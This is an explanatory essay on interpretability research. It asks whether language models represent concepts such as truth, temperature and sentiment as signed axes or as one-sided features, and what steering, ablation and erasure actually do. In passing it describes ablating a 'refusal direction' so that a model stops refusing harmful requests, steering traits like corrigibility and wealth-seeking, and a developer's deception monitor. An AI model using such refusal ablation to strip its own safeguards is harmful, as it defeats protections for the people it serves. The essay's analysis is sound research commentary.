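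They also report the effective rank of the two directions, a measure of how many dimensions the pair uses. It ranges from 1, when the directions lie on one line, to 2, when they are perpendicular and equal in length. The average was 1.73 for the last-token probes and 1.93 for sAwMIL. If the directions are equal in length, these averages correspond to cosines of about −0.8 and −0.5 under the most common definition of effective rank. Other definitions would imply weaker opposition.

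But the training method can produce such values even in a model that has a perfect signed axis for truth. Suppose that each activation has two numbers, the first for truth and the second for how unfamiliar the names are. True statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements with invented names at (0, h). To keep the arithmetic simple, let each probe's direction be the average for its own category minus the average of the other two:

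- is-true: (1.5, −h/2)
- is-false: (−1.5, −h/2)

Both probes have learned that unfamiliar names count against their category, and this shared component makes the directions less opposed. Their cosine is

(h² − 9) / (h² + 9)

The cosine is −1 only if h is zero. It is −0.8 if h is 1, and −0.5 if h is about 1.7. In that last case the three categories are equally far apart, so we would expect −0.5 from any three equally distinct categories, whatever they mean.

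The same calculation also gives −0.8 for a model with two one-sided features, if true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (0, 1) and those that are neither at (0, 0). These points form a triangle of the same shape as in the signed-axis model with h at 1, so we can't tell the two models apart by measuring the triangle's angles. A feature for "lukewarm" would cause the same problem in the test of hot and cold.

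sAwMIL's two directions are less opposed than those of the last-token probes, and this may also be because sAwMIL learns from whole sentences. Its is-true and is-false probes both have to reject the early tokens of a sentence, where the claim is still incomplete. The last-token probes don't have to do this. Each sAwMIL probe therefore probably learns some of the difference between a complete and an incomplete claim, and this second shared component would raise the cosine further.

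Researchers would need two further checks before treating any cosine above −1 as evidence against a signed axis. The first is a noise ceiling, since even exact opposites have a cosine above −1 when their directions are estimated from limited data. The second is which kind of direction the probe finds. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the direction that best separates two groups from the direction along which an activation would have to move to get from one group to the other. The two can differ if the model encodes some other feature at an angle to truth, because the best boundary then tilts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report a cosine between separating directions, so it doesn't directly show how true and false statements lie relative to each other.

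### No truth value, or just an unfamiliar name?

Every statement in the "neither" category contains invented names, and no true or false statement does. The is-neither probe could therefore succeed by detecting strange names, without any information about truth. The probe's success on a new subject doesn't rule this out, because the same kind of program invented the names of cities, medicines and diseases.

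It is also debatable whether these statements lack a truth value. "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago" is about a city that doesn't exist. For Strawson, the question of its truth doesn't arise, which fits the label "neither". On Aristotle's view it is false, and "The city of Staakess is not located in Soldovadago" is true. A model might represent the statement in either of these ways, or it might represent only that it has no information about Staakess. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intend the invented names to stand in for facts that a model hasn't learned, which is a third interpretation.

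One of their own examples favours the simpler explanation. In Llama 3 8B, they applied the probes to a sentence that makes no factual claim, and the is-neither probe didn't respond to it. A signal for having no truth value should have responded, whereas a signal for unfamiliar names would not. A single sentence is weak evidence, but researchers could test the point systematically by varying the names and the truth value separately:

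| Statement | Names | Can the model judge it? | Would a signal for unfamiliar names respond? | Would a signal for "neither" respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | familiar | yes | no | no |
| Staakess is in Soldovadago | invented | no | yes | yes |
| The name "Staakess" begins with S | invented | yes | yes | no |
| The number of people in Paris right now is even | familiar | no | no | yes |

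The last row would also supply the neutral case needed to compare true and false. It uses familiar names and makes a definite claim, but gives the model no basis for classifying it as true or false. With a range of such statements as the baseline, the cosine between the true and false directions should be near −1 if the model uses one signed axis, and near 0 if it uses two one-sided features. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented names need further validation, and suggest using events from after a model's training. Those would work if the names involved were already familiar.

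### What steering adds

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether models use the directions they found. They gave a model the beginning of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and added or subtracted a direction at the last token. They then measured how the log-probability of the correct ending changed, compared with a random ending of the same length. The effect of a direction was

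(change for correct ending when adding − change when subtracting) − (the same difference for the random ending)

They divided this by the spread in the results that their statistical model did not explain, and took the absolute value. The table gives the average over 48 combinations of language model and subject at the stronger of two doses, and the number of combinations with a statistically significant effect.

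| Direction | Average effect | Significant in |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| is-true, last token only | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Truth direction of Bürger and colleagues | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| is-true, sAwMIL | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

Steering with the sAwMIL direction clearly affects the models' answers, and more than steering with the difference in means does. But it works hardly better than the direction of Bürger and colleagues, whose method uses only true and false statements, and the two margins of error overlap widely. The steering results therefore don't favour three separate signals over a single axis.

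Taking the absolute value also removes the sign of the effect, so an effect counts as large whether adding the "true" direction makes the correct ending more or less probable. And because the measure combines adding and subtracting into one difference, it doesn't show whether both had an effect or only one.

The researchers steered only with the is-true direction. If false is the reverse of true, subtracting is-true should have the same effect as adding is-false, and both should make a model more likely to choose wrong answers. If the two are separate features, subtracting is-true might only lower the model's confidence in its answers.

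## Can a network represent that something is missing?

A probe for statements that are neither true nor false may only have detected unfamiliar names such as "Staakess". But a name is unfamiliar because the model has no stored knowledge about it. The more general question is whether a network can have a signal that rises because something is missing.

Such a signal would differ from a one-sided feature, which adds nothing to the activation when its concept is missing. The signal would be like a green light that comes on when the air is clear, rather than a smoke alarm that stays silent.

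### How to build a signal for absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show in *What is Missing?* how an ordinary network can produce a signal that a concept is missing, which they call an *encoded absence*. A unit in the network needs a negative weight from the concept, so that the concept's presence lowers the unit's activation. The unit also needs positive input, or drive, because a negative weight can't make it active by itself. The drive can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a bias, which is a constant that the network adds for every input.

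Suppose an earlier layer has units for "hot", "cold" and "temperature is the subject", each equal to 1 if the text has that property and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the values of three later units, each with a weight of −1 from "cold", before a ReLU sets negative values to zero.

| Unit | Hot soup | Cold soup | Lukewarm soup | Committee meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias unit: 1 − cold | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
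| Subject unit: temperature − cold | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot–cold unit: hot − cold | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The bias unit is active whenever coldness is missing, even if the text has nothing to do with temperature. The subject unit is active only when the text is about temperature and coldness is missing. It resembles Aristotle's privation, the lack of something that one would expect. The hot–cold unit is a signed axis, with opposite signs for hot and cold.

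### A definition that includes opposites

According to Hesse and colleagues, a unit encodes the absence of a concept in a given context if

activation with the concept < activation without it

All three units in the table meet this definition, since adding "cold" lowers each of them by 1. But the hot–cold unit responds to heat, so it is at zero for both lukewarm soup and the committee, even though coldness is missing from both. The definition leaves out the drive that the construction requires to keep a unit active when the concept is missing.

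A stricter test is whether the unit stays active when neither the concept nor its opposite is present. The bias unit passes with both lukewarm soup and the committee, the subject unit passes only with lukewarm soup, and the hot–cold unit fails with both. However, adding a constant of 1 to the hot–cold unit would make its values 2 for hot soup, 0 for cold soup, and 1 for both lukewarm soup and the committee. It would then be active for lukewarm soup but still be a signed axis. The test therefore also needs to compare hot and lukewarm soup, because a unit that represents only the absence of coldness should respond equally to both.

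Hesse and colleagues extend their definition from single units to directions, which makes it even broader. A concept lowers the score along a direction whenever the concept's own direction has a negative dot product with it. In a large space, two unrelated directions have a slightly negative dot product about half the time, so by this definition an arbitrary direction would encode the absence of roughly half of all concepts.

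### Motion, green pixels and dog breeds

The first network that Hesse and colleagues studied is an example of the problem. They built it by hand to imitate a model of how flies detect motion. One output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion, with no bias. It is 1 for left-to-right motion alone and 0 when there is motion both ways, so right-to-left motion suppresses it. But it is also 0 for a still scene, even though right-to-left motion is missing there as well.

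Their second network does better on the stricter test. They trained it to classify images by whether they contained a green pixel, and every image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" averaged 0.22 on images without one and −0.11 after the researchers added one. The other pixels drive this output. Since this network has no biases either, a completely black image would leave the output at zero, so it works like the subject unit.

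The network had also learned to lower its "green pixel" output when red pixels were present, even though these carried no information about the answer. This output encodes the absence of red under the definition, but "green detector" would be a more natural name for it.

Common methods for explaining networks miss these suppressing concepts. One method finds the inputs that activate a unit most. For the motion detector, these inputs show only left-to-right motion, because any right-to-left motion would lower the activation. Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input, so they give none to a missing concept, which has no pixels in the input.

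Hesse and colleagues propose finding the inputs that activate a unit least, and applying attribution to images from other classes, where the suppressing concept shows up as a negative contribution. Both methods revealed the role of right-to-left motion. They identify what lowers a unit's activation, but not whether the unit is active when neither concept is present. Researchers who label a language model's dictionary entries by the passages that activate them most would presumably also miss suppressing concepts.

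The researchers then tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In one network, ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with the kind of patch that activated the unit least. The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for 2,036 of the 2,048 units.

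Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they chose patches separately for each unit that produced low activation, and almost any unit with negative weights will have some patches that lower its activation. They also used only images that already activated the unit strongly, so the experiment doesn't show how units respond when the concept that activates them and the concept that suppresses them are both absent.

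In the illustrated examples, the units seem to contrast similar classes. One unit important for recognising Border Collies responds least to patches showing features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This unit is closer to the motion detector than to the bias unit, although the two breeds are alternatives, not opposites.

Suppression also affects the network's answers, but only slightly on its own. When the researchers pasted in eight patches that lowered the most important unit for an image, the network changed its answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, the network changed its answer 8.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches.

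### When a missing patch means "malignant"

Hesse and colleagues also trained a network to classify skin lesions, after adding a coloured patch to every benign image and no malignant ones. They compared ordinary training with two corrections. The usual correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". Their own correction also penalises it for using the patch as evidence against "malignant". The table shows how often each network classified new images correctly.

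| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Usual correction | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Both penalties | 74% | 88% | 43% |

Without a correction, the network labelled 96 per cent of benign lesions with no patch as malignant. It had learned to treat the missing patch as a sign of cancer, or at least to answer "malignant" by default. With both penalties, accuracy on images without patches averaged 81 per cent, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

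Hesse and colleagues say their strategy "successfully removes the bias", but it seems to remove only part of the bias. In the table, adding a patch to malignant images lowered accuracy from 88 to 43 per cent even with both penalties.

All of these experiments used image models, and Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. Some separate evidence suggests that language models use similar arrangements.

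### Answers that are on by default

In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question appear to be active by default. Interpretability researchers asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and which sport Michael Batkin plays, and traced its responses. The model answered "Basketball" for Jordan and apologised that it had no record of Batkin.

Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Jordan's name activates the suppressing features but Batkin's doesn't, so the "can't answer" features stay active for Batkin. This matches the construction of Hesse and colleagues. It also passes the stricter test, because nothing in the question about Batkin indicates that the answer is unavailable.

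Steering experiments partly support this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and many interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

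The signal also seems to depend on whether the model recognises a name, which isn't the same as knowing the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Some features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

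*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes another default in a language model. The researchers added the direction for a concept, such as "bread", to the model's activations and tested whether the model reported detecting it. One feature in layer 45 supports the default answer, "No", and features that carry evidence of the added concept suppress this "No" feature. Ablating the suppressing features made the "No" feature more active. The "No" feature was only slightly more active for concepts that the model detected less often (correlation −0.23), so it can't be the only influence on the answer.

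The model lacks recognition of a name in one case and evidence of an intervention in the other. Neither case shows that a language model has a signal for when a concept such as temperature doesn't come up in a text.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals of familiarity in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong.

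Using existing sparse autoencoders, the researchers found one dictionary entry that was active mostly on known names and another that was active mostly on unknown ones. In the smaller model, for example, the first was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the second on the invented "Turquoise Submarine". Both entries distinguished known from unknown names in all four subjects.

Two entries don't prove that there are two one-sided features, because a non-negative dictionary would also need two entries for a signed axis of familiarity. The steering results are more informative. The researchers used 100 questions about unknown names and the chat version of the smaller model, which sometimes refuses to answer such questions:

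- Adding the direction for unknown names made it refuse almost every time.
- Removing that direction from everything the model's components write to the residual stream greatly reduced the number of refusals.
- Adding the direction for known names reduced refusals only slightly.

If the two directions were opposite ends of one axis, adding the "known" direction should reduce refusals at least as much as removing the "unknown" one. It didn't, which suggests that they are separate features. However, the two entries may come from different layers, and the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so adding them may have disrupted other processes. The effects were also weaker in the larger model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

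Later layers respond to both signals. In prompts about known names, adding the "unknown" direction reduced attention to the name in certain heads, including heads that retrieve facts about it. Adding the "known" direction increased that attention.

The entry for unknown names resembles the subject unit more than the bias unit, because it needs a name to respond to. But the researchers' selection method partly guarantees this, because they discarded any entry active on more than 2 per cent of randomly chosen tokens, which would have eliminated an entry that is on by default. It's unclear whether the entry's activation rises because recognition fails or because it detects something present, such as an odd combination of words. To find out, researchers would have to test whether features for familiar names suppress the entry, as they appear to suppress similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

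Ferrando and colleagues found a different kind of signal in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, an entry that was active on passages about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Its activation just before the model answered also distinguished correct answers from wrong ones moderately well (AUROC 0.73). This entry detects text about missing information, or the model's uncertainty. It might also respond to the proposed baseline sentence, "The soup's temperature is unknown".

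### Noticing omitted text

A model may also need to notice that a passage is missing from a text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, then asking for the missing ones. The documents are poems, number sequences and changes to computer code.

The score, F1, is 100 if a model lists every missing item and nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the highest average of the 14 models, at 71.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 with extended reasoning, and GPT-4o scored 42.0.

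These results don't show what current models can do. In June 2026, the project's leaderboard, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only 14 models, with the same top score. Wizwand's results page, *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists an average of 81.1 on a validation set for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obtained with a method that involves code. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve the task, so a high score obtained with code may reveal little about the model's representations.

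Fu and colleagues also tested whether three of the models could find inserted lines. All three scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code. Their scores for finding omissions were 56.9 per cent lower on average. But the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so a model could recognise them by their content without comparing the documents. Inserting other lines by the same poet would have been a fairer comparison.

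Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty arises because a deleted line has no position in the copy, so attention has nothing to attend to. To test this, they marked each deletion with "missing line" in angle brackets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1.

The improvement is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also tells the model where to look. And the deleted line isn't missing from the whole prompt, since it is still in the original document. A model could find it with an inhibition-plus-drive signal:

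missing = line in the original − matching line in the copy

The gap also makes two lines adjacent in the copy that weren't adjacent in the original. Attention can use this information, though it may be harder to use than a marker. In the poem prompt, the original came before the copy, so the activations for the original lines couldn't depend on whether a copy followed. The model had to compare the two later, while reading the copy or writing its answer.

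The scoring may partly explain another result. In poems and number sequences, models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the way omissions interrupt the text. But suppose a model finds 80 per cent of missing lines and wrongly lists 5 per cent of the others. In a 1,000-line document, its F1 score would be about 86 with 500 lines missing but only 58 with 50 missing, because false alarms would then outnumber correct answers.

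*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a related problem in language models that check AI-written clinical notes. A verification step upheld 32.2 per cent of suspected wrong doses and 24.6 per cent of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1 per cent of suspected omissions. The paper attributes the low rate for omissions to the lack of any text to point to. People may also disagree more about what a note should have included than about whether a dose is wrong. Markers can't help here, because whoever inserted them would already have to know what was missing.

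The researchers ran an automated search for better instructions, and the best prompt it found told the judge to list items and check for each one. A checklist supplies the drive that Hesse and colleagues' construction requires, since each expected item counts as missing until the judge finds it in the note. Here the expectation is written in the judge's instructions or output. Scores on AbsenceBench and on clinical notes can't show whether models form similar expectations in their activations when they look for omissions.

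## Does subtracting a concept produce its absence or its opposite?

Researchers can also remove a concept by taking its direction out of the model's activations as it runs. If they remove "hot" while the model processes a sentence about hot soup, the model might continue as if the soup were lukewarm, as if it were cold, or in some unrelated way. The outcome depends partly on how the model encodes temperature and partly on which calculation the researchers use to remove "hot".

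### Four operations

Let h be the activation, v a direction of length 1 for the concept, and m the average activation on neutral text. Four common edits are:

- subtraction: h − a v, where a is a fixed amount;
- zeroing: h − (v · h) v;
- setting to neutral: h − (v · (h − m)) v;
- reflection: h − 2 (v · (h − m)) v.

Suppose hot soup scores 3 along v and lukewarm soup scores 1.2, so that v · h = 3 and v · m = 1.2. If cold soup is as far below lukewarm as hot soup is above it, it scores −0.6. The table shows each text's score after each operation.

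| Operation | Hot soup (3) | Lukewarm soup (1.2) | Cold soup (−0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction with a = 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Setting to neutral | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reflection | −0.6 | 1.2 | 3 |

Zeroing leaves hot soup 1.2 below neutral, two thirds of the way from lukewarm to cold. If the axis is signed, the model may therefore treat the soup as cool, although the researcher meant only to remove the heat. If neutral text scored −1.2 instead, zeroing would leave the soup 1.2 above neutral and still somewhat hot. The same baseline problem affects angles. Subtraction has a different drawback, because the step that makes hot soup lukewarm also makes lukewarm soup cold.

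A score of zero has no special meaning in most models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a similar point that an ordinary model trained to predict the next word never learns to treat an input of zeros as missing information. Their model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in words hidden behind a mask token, so it learned to treat that token as a position without information.

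Even a successful ablation can leave it unclear whether the result is a concept's absence or its opposite. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues describes how Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then zeroed this direction in the output of every component. The model stopped refusing harmful requests. But a model that doesn't refuse a request usually complies with it, so its behaviour would look much the same whether zeroing the direction produced the absence of refusal or its opposite.

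### What each operation should do

In the two-feature model used earlier to compare a signed axis with one-sided features, lukewarm soup scores zero on every temperature direction, so zeroing and setting to neutral are the same. For hot soup, reflection is the same as subtracting twice the distance from hot to lukewarm.

| Operation on hot soup | Signed axis | One-sided features, direction from hot and lukewarm text | One-sided features, direction from hot and cold text |
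|---|---|---|---|
| Setting to neutral | lukewarm | lukewarm | half hot and half cold |
| Reflection | cold | a negative amount of "hot" | cold |

No text produces a negative amount of a one-sided feature, so the effect of subtracting past zero depends on how later layers handle negative amounts. If they ignore them, as a ReLU does, subtracting more of the direction should make no further difference once the heat is gone. If the model stores an unrelated concept in the opposite direction, as the toy network stored football opposite soup, the output may shift toward that concept.

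Subtracting a direction computed from hot and cold text turns the "hot" feature off and the "cold" feature on. This produces the opposite of hot even though the model has no single axis running from cold to hot. The same direction works badly for setting the concept to neutral, because the halfway point between hot and cold isn't lukewarm in this model.

### Counterfactuals and erasure

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlterRep, a form of reflection, to test whether BERT uses information about relative clauses, such as "the officers love" in "The skater the officers love is happy." The researchers found eight directions that separate words inside such clauses from words outside them. Earlier work had removed directions like these to erase a feature. AlterRep instead picks one side,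 inside or outside, and reverses any of the word's eight components that fall on the other side. It then multiplies all eight by 4. If the chosen side is negative, a component of 3 becomes −12 and a component of −0.6 becomes −2.4.

If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, placing the verb inside the clause should make "are" more probable, to agree with "officers", and placing it outside should make "is" more probable. Ravfogel and colleagues found this pattern only in the middle layers, although every layer encoded the information. A word is either inside a relative clause or outside it, with no neutral case in between, so the other side of the boundary represents the absence of the feature. This isn't true of a direction for "hot", since something can be neither hot nor cold.

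*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method for erasing a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. The aim is that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activation better than it could by ignoring the activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the edit in a form that, for a concept with two values, reduces to

x′ = x − d (w · (x − μ)) / (w · d)

where d is the difference in means, μ is the average of the whole dataset, and w is d adjusted for how much activations vary in each direction. LEACE therefore measures the amount of the concept along w but removes it along d. The edit is called affine because it starts from μ instead of zero.

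If all directions vary equally, this is the same as setting to neutral, with μ in place of m. Whether μ is neutral depends on the dataset. In the numerical example, a dataset that is half hot and half cold has an average score of 1.2, so erasure makes every text lukewarm. A dataset that is half hot and half lukewarm has an average score of 2.1, so erasure leaves every text halfway between lukewarm and hot. A linear classifier could no longer separate the two groups, but the model might treat both as warm.

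Another version of LEACE uses each text's label. With equal numbers of hot and cold texts, it would lower every hot text's score by 1.8 and raise every cold text's by 1.8. This equalises the two averages and preserves the differences within each group.

Making the two groups' averages equal doesn't remove all the information, however. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still usually rank texts from one group above texts from the other. For example, suppose that after erasure nine out of ten hot texts score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while every cold text scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a random hot text scores higher than a random cold one 90 per cent of the time.

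### Subtracting positive sentiment

The best-known evidence that subtraction produces an opposite comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They computed a sentiment direction for GPT-2 small from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. Then they gave the model the start of a strongly positive film review, ending with "I thought the movie was just very", and subtracted larger and larger multiples of the direction in the first layer. The continuations became more negative but remained at least partly coherent.

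Subtracting the sentiment direction turned positive text negative, whereas removing it (ablation) made a model worse at telling positive from negative. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the direction while the model classified film reviews, the model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy.

GPT-2 small also seems to use both sides of the direction without any intervention. In a sample of web text, words at one end were mostly positive, those at the other end were mostly negative, and those in the middle were mostly neutral. Negation moved a word's score from one side to the other between the first and tenth layers in 96 per cent of 27 examples, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". The median change was 69 per cent, where 100 per cent would presumably be an exact mirror image.

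To avoid pushing activations outside their normal range, Tigges and colleagues also swapped the scores of positive and negative reviews, which keeps each score at a value that real text produces. In Pythia-1.4B, the swap reversed the model's answer for 53.5 per cent of review pairs when they used a direction trained to have this effect, but for only 17.4 per cent when they used the difference in means.

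These results fit a signed axis, but they also fit two one-sided features, because the direction came from both positive and negative words. The prompt also made a neutral completion unlikely, since "The movie was just very" almost has to end with a judgement.

### Proteins that got heavier either way

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, so researchers can use calculations to check the results of steering. In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) used another language model to label the neurons of ESM-2 according to the proteins that activated them most. Some labels mentioned a high value of a property and others a low value. To generate a protein, they repeatedly hid some amino acids in a random sequence, changed the relevant neurons and let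 ESM-2 fill the gaps.

They expected that reversing the neurons for a low value would have the same effect as strengthening those for a high value. In a version of ESM-2 with 35 million parameters, the results depended on the property:

- For the GRAVY score, which measures how strongly a protein repels water, negative steering had the reverse effect of positive steering.
- For the instability index, it had no clear effect in either direction.
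- For molecular weight, reversing the "low" neurons made proteins heavier, as expected, but reversing the "high" neurons made them heavier too.

The result for molecular weight doesn't fit a simple signed axis, but the intervention was also more complicated than subtraction. Banerjee and colleagues replaced each neuron's value z with −10z − 5. This reflects the value around −0.45, the point that the formula leaves unchanged, and makes its distance from that point ten times as large. Neurons that started below −0.45 therefore increased.

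The step was also large enough that general disruption could explain the extra weight. In the positive experiments, Banerjee and colleagues showed that changing random neurons didn't steer the proteins towards a target. Reversing random neurons would show whether disruption alone makes proteins heavier.

### Suppressing a concept without promoting something else

Steerling-8B is an unusually clear test case because its design rules out negative amounts of a concept during training. Before predicting a word, the model expresses its activation as a sum of concept vectors plus a remainder, and each concept's coefficient is between 0 and 1.

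Each concept vector raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others. If a[y] is a concept's effect on the logit of word y, simple subtraction with strength s gives

new logit = old logit − s a[y]

Subtracting a concept's vector lowers the logits of words associated with the concept, but raises those of all words for which a[y] is negative. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the promoted words included "problem" and "breakpoints". These words are neither neutral alternatives to publishing nor its opposite, but their vectors in the output layer happened to point away from the concept's vector.

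Their solution is to subtract only the positive effects:

new logit = old logit − s ReLU(a[y])

Suppose a[y] is 2 for "journal", 0 for "soup" and −1 for "breakpoints". With s = 1, simple subtraction multiplies the probability of "breakpoints" relative to "soup" by about 2.7. The gated version lowers the score for "journal" by the same amount as simple subtraction but leaves the ratio of the other two words unchanged. Madsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with one concept, so it is unclear how often it occurs. Subtracting a vector for "hot" might well make "cold" more probable. The gate applies only to the output, while their full method also subtracts the concept from earlier layers without a gate.

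A gate can also depend on the input. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, remove concepts from image generators, using directions computed from pairs of prompts such as "A picture of a man" with and without "baroque style". They subtract

β (v · h) v

from each part of the image, so that parts with more of the concept change more. With β = 1 this is zeroing, and with β = 2 it is reflection through zero. An optional rule leaves h alone if v · h is negative. In the earlier example with β = 1, the rule would protect cold soup, but lukewarm soup would still fall from 1.2 to 0. Using v · (h − m) both for the rule and for the amount would avoid this. For a concept such as the cartoon dog Snoopy the difference may not matter, since pictures of a different dog and of Pikachu had low scores throughout.

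### Directions that work backwards

Subtracting a direction can even strengthen the concept. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for five traits, including truthfulness, corrigibility and wealth-seeking, in individual attention heads of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For each trait in each model, they found at least three heads whose direction detected the trait well but suppressed it when added. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding more of it made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often.

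Such a direction can arise if later layers subtract a head's output. Suppose two heads both have the value 1 on hot text, and a later layer doubles the first and subtracts the second, giving 2 − 1 = 1. Raising only the second head to 2 lowers the result to 0, even though a high value in that head is a reliable sign of heat. Ferrando and colleagues describe heads in GPT-2 small that play a similar role. These "copy suppression" heads make a word less probable when it appears earlier in the text and the model is already confidently predicting it.

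Torop and colleagues searched for the strongest examples, so their collection doesn't show how common inverted directions are. But they also corrected the signs in an existing steering method that uses many heads at once, which improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments. The table shows the average truthfulness of Gemma's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Aim: more truthful | Aim: less truthful |
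|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Original signs | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Corrected signs | 0.82 | 0.65 |

With the original signs, steering meant to make Gemma less truthful made it slightly more truthful. With the corrected signs, steering worked in both directions, which is consistent with a signed axis but doesn't prove that one exists. The experiment compared the steered model with the unsteered model, not with neutral text, and an answer that isn't truthful isn't necessarily neutral.

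For most of the other traits, a language model rated how strongly the trait was present on a scale from 1 to 4. A reply with none of the trait and a reply with its opposite could both get the lowest score. Scores for corrigibility and for myopia, a preference for short-term rewards, also started between 1.55 and 1.99, so they had much more room to rise than to fall. Even a symmetric direction would therefore look one-sided if the rise and the fall were compared by size.

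Inversion also occurs beyond single heads. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, the ordinary difference in means steered the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers. A vector that works on average can still fail on individual prompts. Torop and colleagues cite earlier work in which 3 to 50 per cent of examples moved the wrong way, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

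### What interventions can't show

A large step can take an activation outside the range that the model normally produces. Researchers often set the step size relative to the length of a typical activation, as Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) do in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. If activations have a length of 100 and hot and cold soup differ by 3.6 along v, a step of 10 per cent of that length is nearly three times the distance from hot to cold. The model's response to such a step may reveal little about how it represents either temperature.

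Adding and subtracting a large vector can also have the same side effect, because transformers rescale the activation before each block processes it. If researchers add a vector of length 100 at right angles to an activation of length 100, the sum has a length of about 141. Rescaling it to 100 shrinks everything the activation already encoded to about 71 per cent of its original size. Subtracting the vector does the same. This might contribute to results such as the proteins that became heavier whether the vector was added or subtracted. Any such shared effect cancels out when a study reports only the difference between adding and subtracting, as the one on truth directions did.

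Because the later layers are nonlinear, the geometry of the directions predicts their effects poorly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering towards one behaviour changed others. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs like this. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is steered, so it can't predict both effects, and it explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fitting. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the distance between the two sets of activations had no meaningful relation to how well steering worked across 50 behaviours.

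The most serious limit on telling absence from opposition is the choice of texts to subtract. Hiramatsu and colleagues contrasted medical questions with general instructions, which mostly lack the medical concept, and unsafe replies with safe ones, which are closer to opposites. They also found that the "unsafe" vector contained components related to refusing requests, so subtracting it could reduce refusals as well as unsafe content.

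Suppose the developer with the deception monitor subtracts the deception direction while the model writes a reply. Because the direction was derived from both honest and deceptive text, the reply should become more honest whether the model uses a signed axis or two one-sided features. To find out which it uses, the developer would need the causal check proposed for hot and cold, where the neutral case would be text that leaves open whether it is honest.
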